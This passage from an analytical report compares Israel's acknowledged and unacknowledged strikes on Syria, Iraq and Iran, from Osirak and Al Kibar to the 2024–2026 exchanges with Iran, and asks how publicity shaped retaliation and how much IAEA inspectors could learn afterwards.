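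Inspectors have now installed cameras there. The uranium is staying in Syria for now, although an American official told Axios in August that removing material from Site 99 would hopefully start soon and finish before the end of the year. Bombing nuclear programmes in other countries can also leave gaps in what inspectors know. The IAEA, for example, has been unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium since the attacks of June 2025.

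### What remains unknown

Nobody has publicly explained where 73 tonnes of uranium came from. Syria had a pilot plant at Homs that extracted yellowcake from phosphoric acid, but inspectors who visited it in 2004 saw only hundreds of kilograms. Most of the uranium must therefore have come from abroad or from production that Syria hid. In *Syria*, Farrey (2026), Britain's delegate to the Board, said there was "a wider story to be told" and asked for updates on the material's origin.

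Al Majalla reports that the programme's technical records have not been recovered, and that it is unclear who took charge of the uranium after Israeli commandos killed General Suleiman in 2008. That person may have moved it during the civil war. Ibrahim Othman, the atomic energy chief whose photographs revealed the reactor, spent years denying that it had existed. According to a professional profile in his name, he left Syria after Assad fell.

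The largest gap is North Korea's role. The evidence that North Koreans helped build the reactor is strong, but it is unclear whether they also supplied uranium, designed the fuel plant or were going to help separate the plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, said the 2026 findings did not "fill in the missing information" about the reprocessing project or Syria's cooperation with North Korea. Grossi said that month nobody had tasked him with investigating the North Korean connection further.

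## Strikes claimed openly: Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025

Israel had destroyed one Arab reactor before it bombed Al Kibar, and it announced that earlier attack the next day. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s crossed into Iraq and wrecked Osirak, the larger of two French-built research reactors near Baghdad, in less than two minutes. Like Al Kibar, the reactor had not yet started up. The two raids were so similar militarily that Osirak is the best available comparison for judging the effect of Israel's silence in 2007.

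### An announcement that almost did not happen

Israel had been working against the Iraqi programme in secret for years. Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Israeli agents damaged the two reactor cores with explosives at a French plant in April 1979, before they could be shipped. Iran, which had been at war with Iraq since September 1980, had already bombed the reactor site, so it was also an obvious suspect when aircraft struck the site again in June 1981.

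At first the Israeli government seemed willing to leave the matter vague. Its deputy defence minister, Mordechai Zippori, told an American official that Israel would wait until someone asked about the attack and then play it down. If Iraq announced it, the prime minister, Menachem Begin, would issue a statement. Time's *Attack* describes an aide waiting all Sunday evening for Begin's permission to release the statement. Begin gave it only on Monday, after Amman Radio had reported a joint Israeli-Iranian raid. For an hour, journalists at Israel Radio refused to believe the statement was genuine, until one of them, Begin's nephew, checked with the prime minister.

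Gartenstein-Ross and Goodman (2009), in *The Attack on Syria's al-Kibar Nuclear Facility*, write that Israel boasted about the 1981 raid before the pilots had returned. Israel's announcement contradicts this. In the text it sent to the Security Council on 8 June, the government reported that "all our aircraft returned safely to base" and said it felt bound to explain its decision to "enlightened public opinion".

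Many people might have believed in 1981 that Iran had bombed Osirak, but Begin gave up that cover by claiming the strike. Olmert had no such cover in 2007, because nobody but Israel could plausibly have bombed Al Kibar. The Jordanian broadcast suggests that Begin's cover was already losing credibility. Begin also faced an election three weeks later, so he had the same temptation to take credit that Olmert resisted.

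### Condemnation and a short-lived penalty

Iraq's foreign minister sent the UN Security Council a telegram the day after the raid. The Council discussed the attack at nine meetings, and on 19 June all fifteen members, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The resolution "strongly condemns" the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and calls it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It asks Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. It also considers Iraq entitled to redress for the destruction, "responsibility for which has been acknowledged by Israel".

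Because of Begin's statement, the Council did not have to establish who had attacked, and Iraq could ask for compensation from a government that had admitted causing the damage. In 2007, by contrast, Syria told the Council that there was no damage.

Israel would probably have faced condemnation in 1981 even if it had said nothing. The resolution rests largely on Iraq's legal position. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and the IAEA had said these worked satisfactorily. Syria had hidden its reactor from the agency. Because the two cases differ in both the attacker's openness and the target's legal position, silence alone cannot explain why the 1981 strike drew a unanimous resolution and the 2007 strike drew no debate.

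The resolution imposed no sanctions. Washington went a little further and suspended delivery of four F-16s, saying Israel had broken American law by using American-built planes in the raid. Israel's Foreign Ministry (1981) replied that it very much regretted the decision. According to Israel National News, the United States quietly lifted the suspension less than three months later. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then the defence secretary, sent the man who had commanded Israel's air force a photograph of the bombed reactor with a note of thanks.

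The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* argues that the quarrel weakened Ronald Reagan's influence over Begin just as Begin started a run of bold moves: bombing the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Beirut, annexing the Golan Heights and invading Lebanon. But this hurt Washington more than it hurt Begin. Avoiding another Resolution 487 would have been a fairly weak reason for Israel to keep quiet in 2007.

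### Why Iraq did not retaliate

Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, had no room to deny the strike, because Israel had told the world exactly what it had destroyed. Begin said Israel had "nothing to apologize for", and one delegate in the Security Council debate accused Israel of "reveling publicly" in the attack. If public humiliation were enough to force a leader to retaliate, Saddam would have retaliated.

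Iraq did not strike back. It had been fighting Iran for nearly nine months, shared no border with Israel, and could hardly fight a second war. Ten years later it did fire missiles at Israel, but that was during the Gulf War, when Saddam hoped to draw Israel into the fighting and split the coalition against him.

Iraq's restraint is a strong counterexample to the idea that a state will leave a strike unanswered only if the attacker stays silent. But Saddam had unusually good reasons to hold back. Unlike Saddam in 1981, Assad in 2007 was not fighting another war, and he had a border with Israel and missiles that could reach its cities. Osirak is therefore weak evidence on whether silence helps to restrain a leader who has the means to fight.

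### The programme that followed

Saddam's response was slower and hidden. In *Revisiting Osirak*, a history of Iraq's nuclear work that uses new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". The raid also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but a decade later it was on the threshold of a weapons capability. Before the raid, the Iraqi effort was "both directionless and disorganized", according to a passage from her study quoted by USC Dornsife.

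The usual figures for the programme come from Reiter, who says it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These numbers are very round, and some of his evidence comes from the accounts of Iraqi scientists. A former co-author has accused one of them, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggeration. The figures are best read as a sign of a very large expansion.

According to Reiter, the expansion began in September 1981, when Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the NPT. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was gone, while Iraq built a second programme where they were not looking. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants.

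Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about whether the raid enlarged an existing Iraqi effort to build a bomb or started one. Reiter writes that Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, while Braut-Hegghammer finds no weapons programme before the raid.

Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it faced an American-led coalition in 1991. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's version of this argument the best. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to abandon plutonium and enrich uranium instead, which created engineering and supply problems it could not solve in time. Braut-Hegghammer's finding about the harder route partly supports him. In 2002 Ehud Barak, later Olmert's defence minister, put the delay at as much as 15 years.

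How long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on how much plutonium Osirak could have produced. Iraq had originally asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, the type Syria later built, but France supplied a light-water research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. Estimates of its output ranged from one kilogram a year, according to the CIA, to eight, according to Israel. Tamsett assumed 25 kilograms a year, which Reiter thinks is far too high. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about five kilograms of plutonium. To divert enough for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move heavy, highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, with French technicians at the site. France could have responded by cutting off the reactor's fuel supply.

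Reiter makes a convincing case that this reactor was a poor route to a bomb. His prediction of what Saddam would have done without the raid is less convincing. If Saddam wanted a bomb and could not get one from Osirak, he might well have started a secret programme even without the raid. Reiter answers that the attack probably made him start sooner. By August 1990 Iraq had a working centrifuge for enriching uranium and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994. The 1991 war interrupted that work, but nobody planning the raid in 1981 could have counted on it.

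Begin's announcement probably had little to do with Saddam's response. Saddam wanted to deter Israel because he knew it had bombed his reactor, and he would have known that without a press statement. Assad also knew who had bombed his reactor, yet there is no sign that he tried to build another.

Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, offers a better explanation for the difference. She suggests that states with little nuclear industry may find it too expensive to rebuild, or may struggle to find another supplier. Bombing a state that can already produce its own fissile material may instead speed up its pursuit of a weapon. Writing in 2011, she gave Iran as an example of such a state. Syria had depended heavily on North Korean help, so it was closer to the first kind.

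### Twelve days in June 2025

The Israeli attack on Iran began on 13 June 2025. The day before, the IAEA's Board had found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost twenty years, according to Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say*. Israel bombed nuclear sites and missile factories and killed senior officers and nuclear scientists. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* reports that Iran called the attack an act of war and retaliated with waves of drones and dozens of ballistic missiles. The two countries had already attacked each other directly in 2024.

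On 21 June American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Donald Trump, the American president, announced the attack himself. Two days later Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving advance warning. Nobody was hurt, and Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning. He announced a ceasefire the same day.

Israel and the United States had both claimed their attacks openly, yet Iran fired at Israel for days and answered the Americans with a single salvo. The claims cannot explain that difference. Israel was waging a campaign that killed much of Iran's military leadership, while the United States had struck three sites in one night. Iran also had a strong reason to keep the world's strongest air force from joining the campaign permanently.

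Israel could not realistically have kept quiet about an operation of this size, because millions of Iranians could see and hear it. The war is therefore poor evidence of what would have happened if Israel had publicly claimed a single raid on a remote building like Al Kibar.

### How a public reply can end an exchange

Israel stayed silent about Al Kibar to reduce the audience costs Assad would face if he did not retaliate. Iran dealt with its own audience costs by attacking Al Udeid in full view of its people and allies, but it limited the damage so that the Americans had little reason to respond.

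The details of Iran's attack helped prevent further escalation. Iran chose a major American base, so its leaders could present the strike as a serious blow to the United States. They announced that they had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs, which made the reply look equal and complete. Iran's warning gave the Americans time to protect their people and prepare their air defences. With no American deaths to avenge, Trump could call the response weak, say that his own strikes had succeeded, and stop.

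This arrangement depended on publicity, because a secret salvo would have done nothing for the Iranian leaders' reputation. Assad might have tried something similar in 2007 by firing a few missiles at an empty stretch of an Israeli air base, but that would have drawn more attention to the building he was pretending was unimportant.

A limited reply is also riskier than no reply. A missile can get through and kill people, or the other side can misread the warning. Even after an exchange that goes as planned, nervous air-defence crews may fire at the wrong target. In January 2020, after an American air strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq and then, while still on high alert, shot down a Ukrainian passenger plane by mistake.

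The attacker must also want to stop. Trump did in June 2025, and he got Israel to stop too. If he had planned a longer campaign, the warning would probably have saved lives without ending the fighting.

### The uranium nobody can find

Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Enriching it to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons would take little further work and would produce enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed facilities. In September 2026, as Murphy reported, the IAEA noted that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of this material more than a year earlier. Inspectors no longer had the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that would show where the uranium was.

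In a June 2026 document quoted by JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, the agency said it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. The Board voted 21 to 3 that month to demand an account of the stockpile and access to the sites, with Russia, China and Niger voting against.

According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA had also planned to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Iran had declared the plant the day before. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again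 demanded access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

Silence gave Assad time to bury evidence, but these cases suggest that an openly claimed strike is no better for inspectors. After the 1981 strike, they could see the ruins of Osirak but missed the programme that replaced it. After the 2025 strikes, they knew what had been bombed and roughly how much uranium Iran had owned, but they lost track of the uranium. In each country, how much inspectors could learn afterwards depended mostly on whether the government gave them access.

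The gap in Iran is also more dangerous than the one in Syria, because Iran's stockpile has already been through most of the enrichment a weapon requires, while Assad's hidden uranium was natural. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the IAEA judged that the June 2025 strikes had delayed the programme by only months.

### The war of 2026

The ceasefire lasted eight months. On 28 February 2026, after Iran refused to end all enrichment, the United States and Israel attacked again. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump urged Iranians to take over their government.

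Iran retaliated on a large scale this time. The Council on Foreign Relations lists missile and drone attacks on American bases in five countries, on Israel, and on airports and oil facilities in the Gulf. Iran also effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, one of the world's main oil routes, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. The Human Rights Activists News Agency has documented 1,701 civilian deaths in Iran, an incomplete count. Task & Purpose's *Tracking America's latest conflict* reported at least 21 American military deaths by late July.

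A truce on 7 April reduced the fighting without ending it. Annahar's *Escalation and fragile ceasefire* (2026) records new clashes between Israel and Iran on 7 June. Ynet reported that American aircraft struck Iran three days later, the day of an IAEA Board vote in Vienna, and that Iran fired back at countries in the region. On 14 June the two governments agreed, through Pakistani mediation, to a sixty-day halt and the reopening of the strait. Each has since accused the other of breaking the deal.

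*US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported in early November that Trump had given his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting. By early December the talks had stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks of the war, and the blockade remained in place.

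Iran's limited reply in June 2025 therefore ended one exchange but left the dispute over enrichment unresolved. It was also a poor guide to how Iran would respond in 2026. Iran's leaders could reply once and stop after the attack on three nuclear sites, but not after the attackers killed the head of state and invited the public to overthrow the remaining leaders.

### What the open claims changed

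Israel openly claimed its strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025. The first led to condemnation and the second was part of a war, but the publicity probably caused neither outcome by itself. If Israel had refused to comment on either attack, the UN Security Council would still have had the destruction of a legal reactor to discuss in 1981, and Iran would still have been under attack in 2025.

The two cases rule out the simplest argument for silence, that a struck government must go to war unless it can pretend nothing happened. Saddam was humiliated more publicly than Assad and did not retaliate, so a strike can go unanswered even when the attacker claims it. Iran chose a limited reply at Al Udeid. Silence could still matter to a leader who is able to fight but would rather not, and who has no limited reply that he trusts the other side to accept. Assad may have been such a leader in September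 2007, but Saddam was not, because most of his army was facing Iran.

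## Later unacknowledged attacks in Syria and Iran

On the evening of 1 August 2008, less than eleven months after the strike on Al Kibar, Israeli naval commandos came ashore near the Syrian port of Tartus. They shot and killed General Muhammad Suleiman, who had run the reactor project, at his seaside house. Israel said nothing about this attack either. Over the next sixteen years it declined to acknowledge many more attacks in Syria and Iran, and the Syrian and Iranian governments did not always stay quiet.

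### The killing of General Suleiman

Olmert described the shooting in a book published in 2026. According to Ynet, he wrote that snipers took up positions about 150 metres away on opposite sides of the terrace, fired three rounds while Suleiman was at dinner with guests, and withdrew to a boat. The book is strong evidence that Israel did it, but a former prime minister's account is not an official acknowledgment.

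Syria responded with a news blackout. Two days after the shooting, American diplomats in Damascus reported in a secret cable, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), that security men had sealed off and searched the beach district and that journalists in Syria had orders not to cover the story. The government waited until 6 August to confirm that an army officer had been assassinated and that it was investigating. Its full statement, quoted in Daily News Egypt's *Syria eyed Israel for 2008 killing, says leaked US cable*, is two sentences long and names no suspect. After the raid on the reactor, by contrast, Syria had named Israel within a day.

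The diplomats called the Israelis "the most obvious suspects" and gave three reasons why Syria might not accuse them. Syria might not know who was responsible, an accusation could wreck the indirect peace talks, and publicity would expose another lapse by its security services.

Unlike the raid on Al Kibar, the shooting had other plausible suspects, among them Lebanese militants and Suleiman's rivals inside the regime. French officials told the Americans that it seemed to be a "mafia-like hit" arising from a feud around Assad, according to Naharnet's *WikiLeaks*. Israel therefore had some plausible deniability, which its silence helped preserve.

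Assad also had a private reason to let the matter drop. The Intercept's *Israeli Special Forces Assassinated Senior Syrian Official* cites another American cable, which reported that investigators had found $80 million in cash in Suleiman's home. Assad feared that his friend had betrayed him and told the investigators to trace the money instead of looking for the killer.

Some of the men around Assad were unhappy with this. On 14 August the embassy sent a second cable, also on Scoop, relaying an informant's account of an angry meeting of Syria's Higher Policy Council two days earlier. Security chiefs complained that the government was "all but ignoring" the assassination. They asked why Syria was still talking to the Israelis if they had done it. Assad's brother Maher tried to find a compromise. The diplomats concluded that the regime had so far kept the quarrel private, and the talks went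 on.

The account comes from one unnamed informant, but it is rare evidence of the pressure on Assad after an unacknowledged attack. A press blackout could keep ordinary Syrians from demanding revenge, but not security chiefs who already knew that Suleiman was dead. Assad therefore still faced an audience cost inside the regime, whereas in 2007 few officers had known enough to impose one.

Suleiman's death may also have helped protect the secret of Al Kibar. ElBaradei told a meeting in Vienna that the IAEA's "interlocutor" in Damascus had been killed, and diplomats assumed he meant Suleiman. The Los Angeles Times took the remark to imply that the killing had slowed the agency's inquiry.

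### Bombing Syria without comment

From 2013 Israel carried out hundreds of air strikes in Syria against Iranian forces, their allies and arms shipments bound for Hezbollah. Israelis called this the "war between the wars". The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace, notes that Israel rarely claimed an individual attack. The Associated Press gave the usual explanation, that Israel feared setting off a reaction, in *Israel confirms Syria strike, ends mission on Lebanon border* (Lethbridge News Now, January 2019).

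*What Happened to Israel's Policy of Ambiguity vis-à-vis Syria?* (Even, 2018) lists three conditions for a policy of ambiguity. The attacks must be clandestine, the attacker must not take responsibility, and the attacker must keep the secret for longer than its operations require. An attacker that breaks any one of these conditions departs from the policy.

Israeli officials repeatedly broke their silence about the attacks. In March 2017 Netanyahu said that Israel attacked whenever it had the intelligence and the means. That August the outgoing air force commander, Amir Eshel, told the newspaper Haaretz that his aircraft had hit weapons meant for Hezbollah and other groups nearly a hundred times in five years. He said they had worked "under the radar" to avoid dragging Israel into a war.

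According to Even, Assad never responded to these attacks. He thinks ambiguity helped, but that the main reason was probably Assad's fear of fighting Israel during a civil war. His ranking of silence second is telling because he wants Israel to keep a low profile.

Silence could not prevent accidents either. In September 2018, Syrian air defences responding to an Israeli raid mistakenly shot down a Russian military aircraft. Russia then restricted where Israel could attack.

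By that time Israel was speaking more openly. In May 2018, during an exchange of fire with Iranian forces in Syria, the Israeli army published a map of the positions it said it had hit, as Business Insider reported. On 13 January 2019 Netanyahu told his cabinet that Israel had struck Iranian and Hezbollah targets in Syria hundreds of times, and he claimed an attack on Damascus airport two days earlier. The outgoing chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, claimed responsibility in the New York Times for thousands of strikes that he said Israel had carried out "without claiming responsibility or asking for credit". Later that month the army announced attacks on Twitter as they happened, according to *Lifting the veil* (Wermenbol, 2019).

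Netanyahu's opponents tied his admission to the coming election, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu confirms Israel responsible for strikes in Syria*. *The Campaign against Iran in Syria*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, also offers strategic reasons: Donald Trump had just said that he was withdrawing American troops from Syria, and Israel wanted Iran to know that Israel's limits still applied.

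In Even's view, the boasting was a mistake because it would humiliate Iran's leaders and put pressure on them to respond. Some of what followed fits his warning. On 16 January the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Israel with precision missiles, and on 20 January Israel intercepted a missile fired from Syria towards the Golan Heights. But foreign media had reported an Israeli strike near Damascus airport earlier that day, and Israel's military spokesman said the Iranians had planned the launch months before, which would mean they planned it before Netanyahu's boast.

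The big war that Even feared did not come in 2019, and Israel gradually moved back towards silence. In 2022 another INSS paper, *Five Good Years for the Campaign between Wars in Syria*, still attributed the air strikes to Israel "according to foreign sources". Global Issues' *UN calls for restraint following Iran consulate attack in Syria* (2024) reports that a senior UN official told the Security Council that Israel rarely claimed particular attacks but that its officials repeatedly acknowledged operating in Syria. By then the campaign was an open secret, and Israeli ministers hinted at it.

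After Assad fell, Israel again openly claimed its attacks in Syria, including one near the presidential palace and another on the army's headquarters in Damascus. In August 2025, however, it declined to confirm a helicopter raid at al-Kiswah, near the capital, in which Syrian media said commandos spent more than two hours on the ground. Ynet's *Israeli operation in Syria signals return to ambiguity* called this a return to "plausible deniability", although there was little doubt that the helicopters were Israeli. Ahmed al-Sharaa's government did not go to war over the claimed attacks or the unclaimed one, but it had very little to fight with because Israel had destroyed nearly all of the old regime's strategic weapons.

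### The consular building in Damascus

Iran was a stronger opponent than Syria, and in April 2024 it answered an unacknowledged attack with its first direct strike on Israel. On 1 April, missiles levelled an Iranian consular building beside the embassy in Damascus. They killed Mohammad Reza Zahedi, who commanded operations in Syria and Lebanon for the Quds Force, the foreign arm of the Revolutionary Guards. The Iran Primer lists seven dead Iranian officers, three of them generals. The Associated Press, in a report carried by the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, reported twelve deaths in all, including two Iranian generals.

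The Israeli army would not comment on who had carried out the attack, but its spokesman, Daniel Hagari, defended the choice of target. He told CNN, "This is no consulate and this is no embassy", and said the building was a disguised Quds Force base.

Iran did not use whatever room for denial this left. The same day, it accused Israel in a letter to the UN that gave the time of the attack to the minute (Iran's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 1 April 2024 from the Chargé d'affaires*, 2024). State media named Zahedi among the dead. The next day Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly promised that "the evil regime will be punished", which made it harder for him to do nothing.

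Most members of the UN Security Council condemned the strike at an emergency meeting on 2 April 2024, according to The Iran Primer. A UN summary of a later debate records Russia's complaint that the United States, Britain and France had blocked a press statement. The Council had not debated the Al Kibar strike. Israel was as unwilling to claim the 2024 attack as it had been in 2007, but Iran, unlike Syria, wanted everyone to know about it.

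Overnight on 13 April, Iran launched 170 drones, at least 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Israel claimed that it and its partners had intercepted 99 per cent of them (Gambrell, 2024). Four ballistic missiles hit an air base in southern Israel and did minor damage, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel*.

Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs justified the barrage as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, citing the attack on its diplomatic premises, and said it had taken care to limit escalation. Iran also told Washington during the attack that it planned nothing further. The New Arab reported that Iran declared the matter "concluded". The American ambassador to the UN replied that Iran had meant to cause significant damage and death. Both accounts could be true, since a government can aim to hurt its enemy once and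 then stop.

### The strike near Isfahan

On 14 April, Hossein Salami, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards, announced "a new equation" under which Iran would retaliate for every Israeli attack. Five days later Israel attacked Iran itself, and Iran did not retaliate.

The 19 April strike hit near the central city of Isfahan. Israel did not claim it. American officials told reporters that Israel had fired missiles. Iranian officials spoke only of a few small drones, which they said air defences had shot down, and blamed "infiltrators" inside the country. A spokesman for Iran's space agency said that there had been "no air attack from outside". A senior official told Reuters that Iran had no plans to retaliate. The IAEA confirmed that the nuclear sites in the area were undamaged.

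Iran was probably hiding a real loss. Netanyahu told parliament on 18 November 2024 that in April Israel had destroyed one of four Russian-made S-300 air-defence batteries around Tehran, according to *Netanyahu says Israel's October attack hit a component in Iran nuclear program* (Rabinovitch, 2024). Jewish Insider (2024) quotes him using the words "destroyed by us". Isfahan is more than 300 kilometres from Tehran, so he may have described the battery's location loosely. Losing a major weapon like an S-300 battery is far more serious than shooting down three small drones.

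This attack came closest to repeating the zone of denial that Israel had offered Assad. Salami's promise covered every Israeli attack, so Iran could avoid breaking it by maintaining that Israel had not attacked, and Israel's silence made that easier. The American leaks did not disrupt the arrangement, just as the American disclosure of 2008 had not.

Still, Iran had other reasons to hold back. The strike caused little visible damage and no publicly reported deaths, and Iran's leaders could point at home to their recent barrage of more than 300 weapons. Israel had warned on 10 April that it would attack inside Iran if Iran attacked from its own territory. A second barrage would probably have brought a much larger Israeli reply.

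### The killing of Ismail Haniyeh

On 31 July 2024 Israel killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of the Palestinian group Hamas, while he was visiting Tehran. Israel did not confirm its role. Iran blamed Israel anyway but launched no attack for two months.

On 1 October Iran fired at least 180 ballistic missiles at Israel. According to the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *Spotlight on Iran*, Salami put the number at 200 and named Haniyeh's death and the violation of Iran's sovereignty among his reasons. He also cited the deaths of Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and the Iranian general Abbas Nilforoushan, whom an Israeli air strike on Beirut had killed four days earlier. Israel had announced that it killed Nasrallah.

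Iran was therefore responding to both a claimed attack and an unclaimed one, and its officials indicated that the claimed one had been decisive. In statements collected by The Iran Primer, the chief of staff, Mohammad Hossein Bagheri, described a hard period of restraint after Haniyeh's death, when Western governments were promising a ceasefire in Gaza. After Nasrallah and Nilforoushan died, he said, "the situation was no longer tolerable". Iran's president and foreign minister also attributed the delay to the hope of a ceasefire. None of them mentioned Israel's silence, but they had reason to present the delay as statesmanship and would have had little reason to admit it if the silence had made waiting easier.

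If Nasrallah had lived, Iran might never have fired missiles in response to Haniyeh's killing. The case is therefore weak evidence that the killing alone would have led to an attack, but better evidence that a government can still retaliate after two quiet months. Iran continued to hold Haniyeh's death as a grievance and used it to justify an attack when it had further reasons to fight.

Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, admitted on 23 December 2024 that his country had killed the Hamas leader Haniyeh, in a speech threatening the leaders of the Houthis in Yemen. The Washington Examiner's *Israel admits responsibility for Haniyeh assassination in Tehran for first time* quotes him promising to do the same to them, "just as we did to Haniyeh". According to Iran International's *Israel publicly admits killing Hamas leader Haniyeh in Tehran*, the admission suggested that Israel was less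 worried about an Iranian response after the damage it had done to Iran and its allies. Iran did not attack in response to the admission.

### When the target stayed quiet

Non-acknowledgment alone does not prevent retaliation. Iran retaliated within two weeks for the unclaimed attack in Damascus. By contrast, Israel claimed the large attack of 26 October 2024, when its aircraft struck Iran in three waves in response to Iran's missile attack of 1 October. According to Netanyahu, the strikes destroyed the three remaining S-300 batteries around Tehran and badly damaged missile production. Iran made threats but did not fire at Israel again until the war of June 2025.

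| Attack | Did Israel claim it at the time? | Loss visible to the public | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleiman, 1 August 2008 | No | One little-known general | None |
| Consular building in Damascus, 1 April 2024 | No | A diplomatic building and several senior officers | More than 300 drones and missiles after 12 days |
| Near Isfahan, 19 April 2024 | No | Very little | None |
| Haniyeh in Tehran, 31 July 2024 | No | A famous guest of the Iranian government | None for two months, then cited as one reason for at least 180 missiles |
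| Iranian military sites, 26 October 2024 | Yes | Air defences and missile plants | None before the June 2025 war |

The deaths of senior people mattered most when the public knew about them. Suleiman was closer to Assad than Zahedi was to Khamenei, but Syria kept Suleiman's death out of the newspapers for days, while Iran announced Zahedi's almost at once. Iran could hardly have hidden it, because the missiles struck in daylight in the middle of a foreign capital. Zahedi had also kept a low profile, so fame does not explain the difference.

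Iran did not always respond with missiles, even when a death was publicly known. In December 2023 an air strike outside Damascus, also attributed to Israel, killed another Iranian general, Razi Mousavi, and Iran did not fire at Israel from its own territory. The building hit in April had diplomatic status, which allowed Iran to call the strike an attack on Iran itself and gave it a legal argument for retaliating. The April strike was also the second such killing in just over three months. Iran's justification cited "recurring" Israeli aggression, so it may have been losing patience regardless of where the strike landed.

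The limited damage at Isfahan made that attack easy to ignore, but it cannot explain why Iran also held its fire in October, when Israel did far more harm. Both times, Iran had recently launched a large barrage, so its leaders could tell their supporters that they had already stood up to Israel. By late October Iran had also lost much of its air defence and would have been more exposed to the next Israeli raid.

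Israel's silence was probably most useful at Isfahan, where Iran already had good reasons to stop and needed only an explanation to give its own public. Iran wanted the Damascus attack known and had promised to avenge it, and Israel's refusal to comment made no visible difference.

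## Why a struck state may stay quiet

Israel did not claim responsibility for the attack on the Iranian consular building in Damascus in April 2024 or the strike near Isfahan eighteen days later. Iran answered the first with more than 300 drones and missiles but played down the second. Political scientists have tried to explain why a government that knows who attacked it sometimes helps hide the attacker's identity. They developed their theories mostly by studying other kinds of conflict, so applying them to a single air raid takes some care.

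### Rivals who keep each other's secrets

Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) offers the fullest theory. It starts with rival powers that have taken opposite sides in a limited war and would all suffer badly in a much bigger one. Hawks at home may demand revenge for every loss, and each government may mistake a rival's limited move for the start of an all-out attack.

Secrecy eases both problems. A leader whose public has not heard of an attack can leave it unanswered with little political damage. An enemy that sees a government accept the disadvantages of acting covertly can also infer that it wants to win only within limits. Shulsky (2019), reviewing the book *Secret Wars*, explains that a government that intervenes covertly has to limit its forces and weapons, put up with clumsier logistics and forgo the credit for standing by its allies.

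According to Carson, other major powers almost always detect a covert intervention. The rival government can then expose it, which would stir up hawks on both sides, or stay silent, which signals that it also wants to limit the conflict. Carson calls this shared secrecy collusion, though it is mostly tacit.

The most striking example in Winter-Levy's *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019) is the Soviet airmen who took part in every major air battle of the Korean War from late 1950 until spring 1953. The paper quotes American intelligence memos from 1951 and 1952 that described a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, flying more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions. Later estimates, which include anti-aircraft crews, run from 40,000 to 70,000 people over the whole war, and Soviet records credit them with shooting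 down 1,097 enemy aircraft. Washington knew that Soviet pilots were shooting at American ones but kept it from the American public until it declassified the documents about half a century later.

Carson thinks non-acknowledgment remains useful even after the press has exposed an operation, though less so. He borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to a theatre. The performers all see what happens backstage but cooperate to hide it from the audience so that the play can go on. In Carson's version, the performers are the rival governments, the audience is the public, and the play is a limited war.

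After the strike on Al Kibar, Olmert did not publicly claim credit for the successful raid, even though he was unpopular. That kind of sacrifice makes restraint believable. Assad's government responded with a letter to the UN that reported no damage. Each side had given the other a reason to think it did not want a war.

But Carson built the theory for outside powers that intervene in wars. In his reply to reviewers in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020), he says he limited it to crises and conflicts already in motion. Israel and Syria were not fighting in September 2007. The bombing took less than 15 minutes, so the two governments could not develop an understanding over months, as the superpowers did in Korea. Assad was also hiding his own secret, not someone else's as the Americans were in Korea, so he would have had a reason to keep quiet even if he had not feared a wider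 war.

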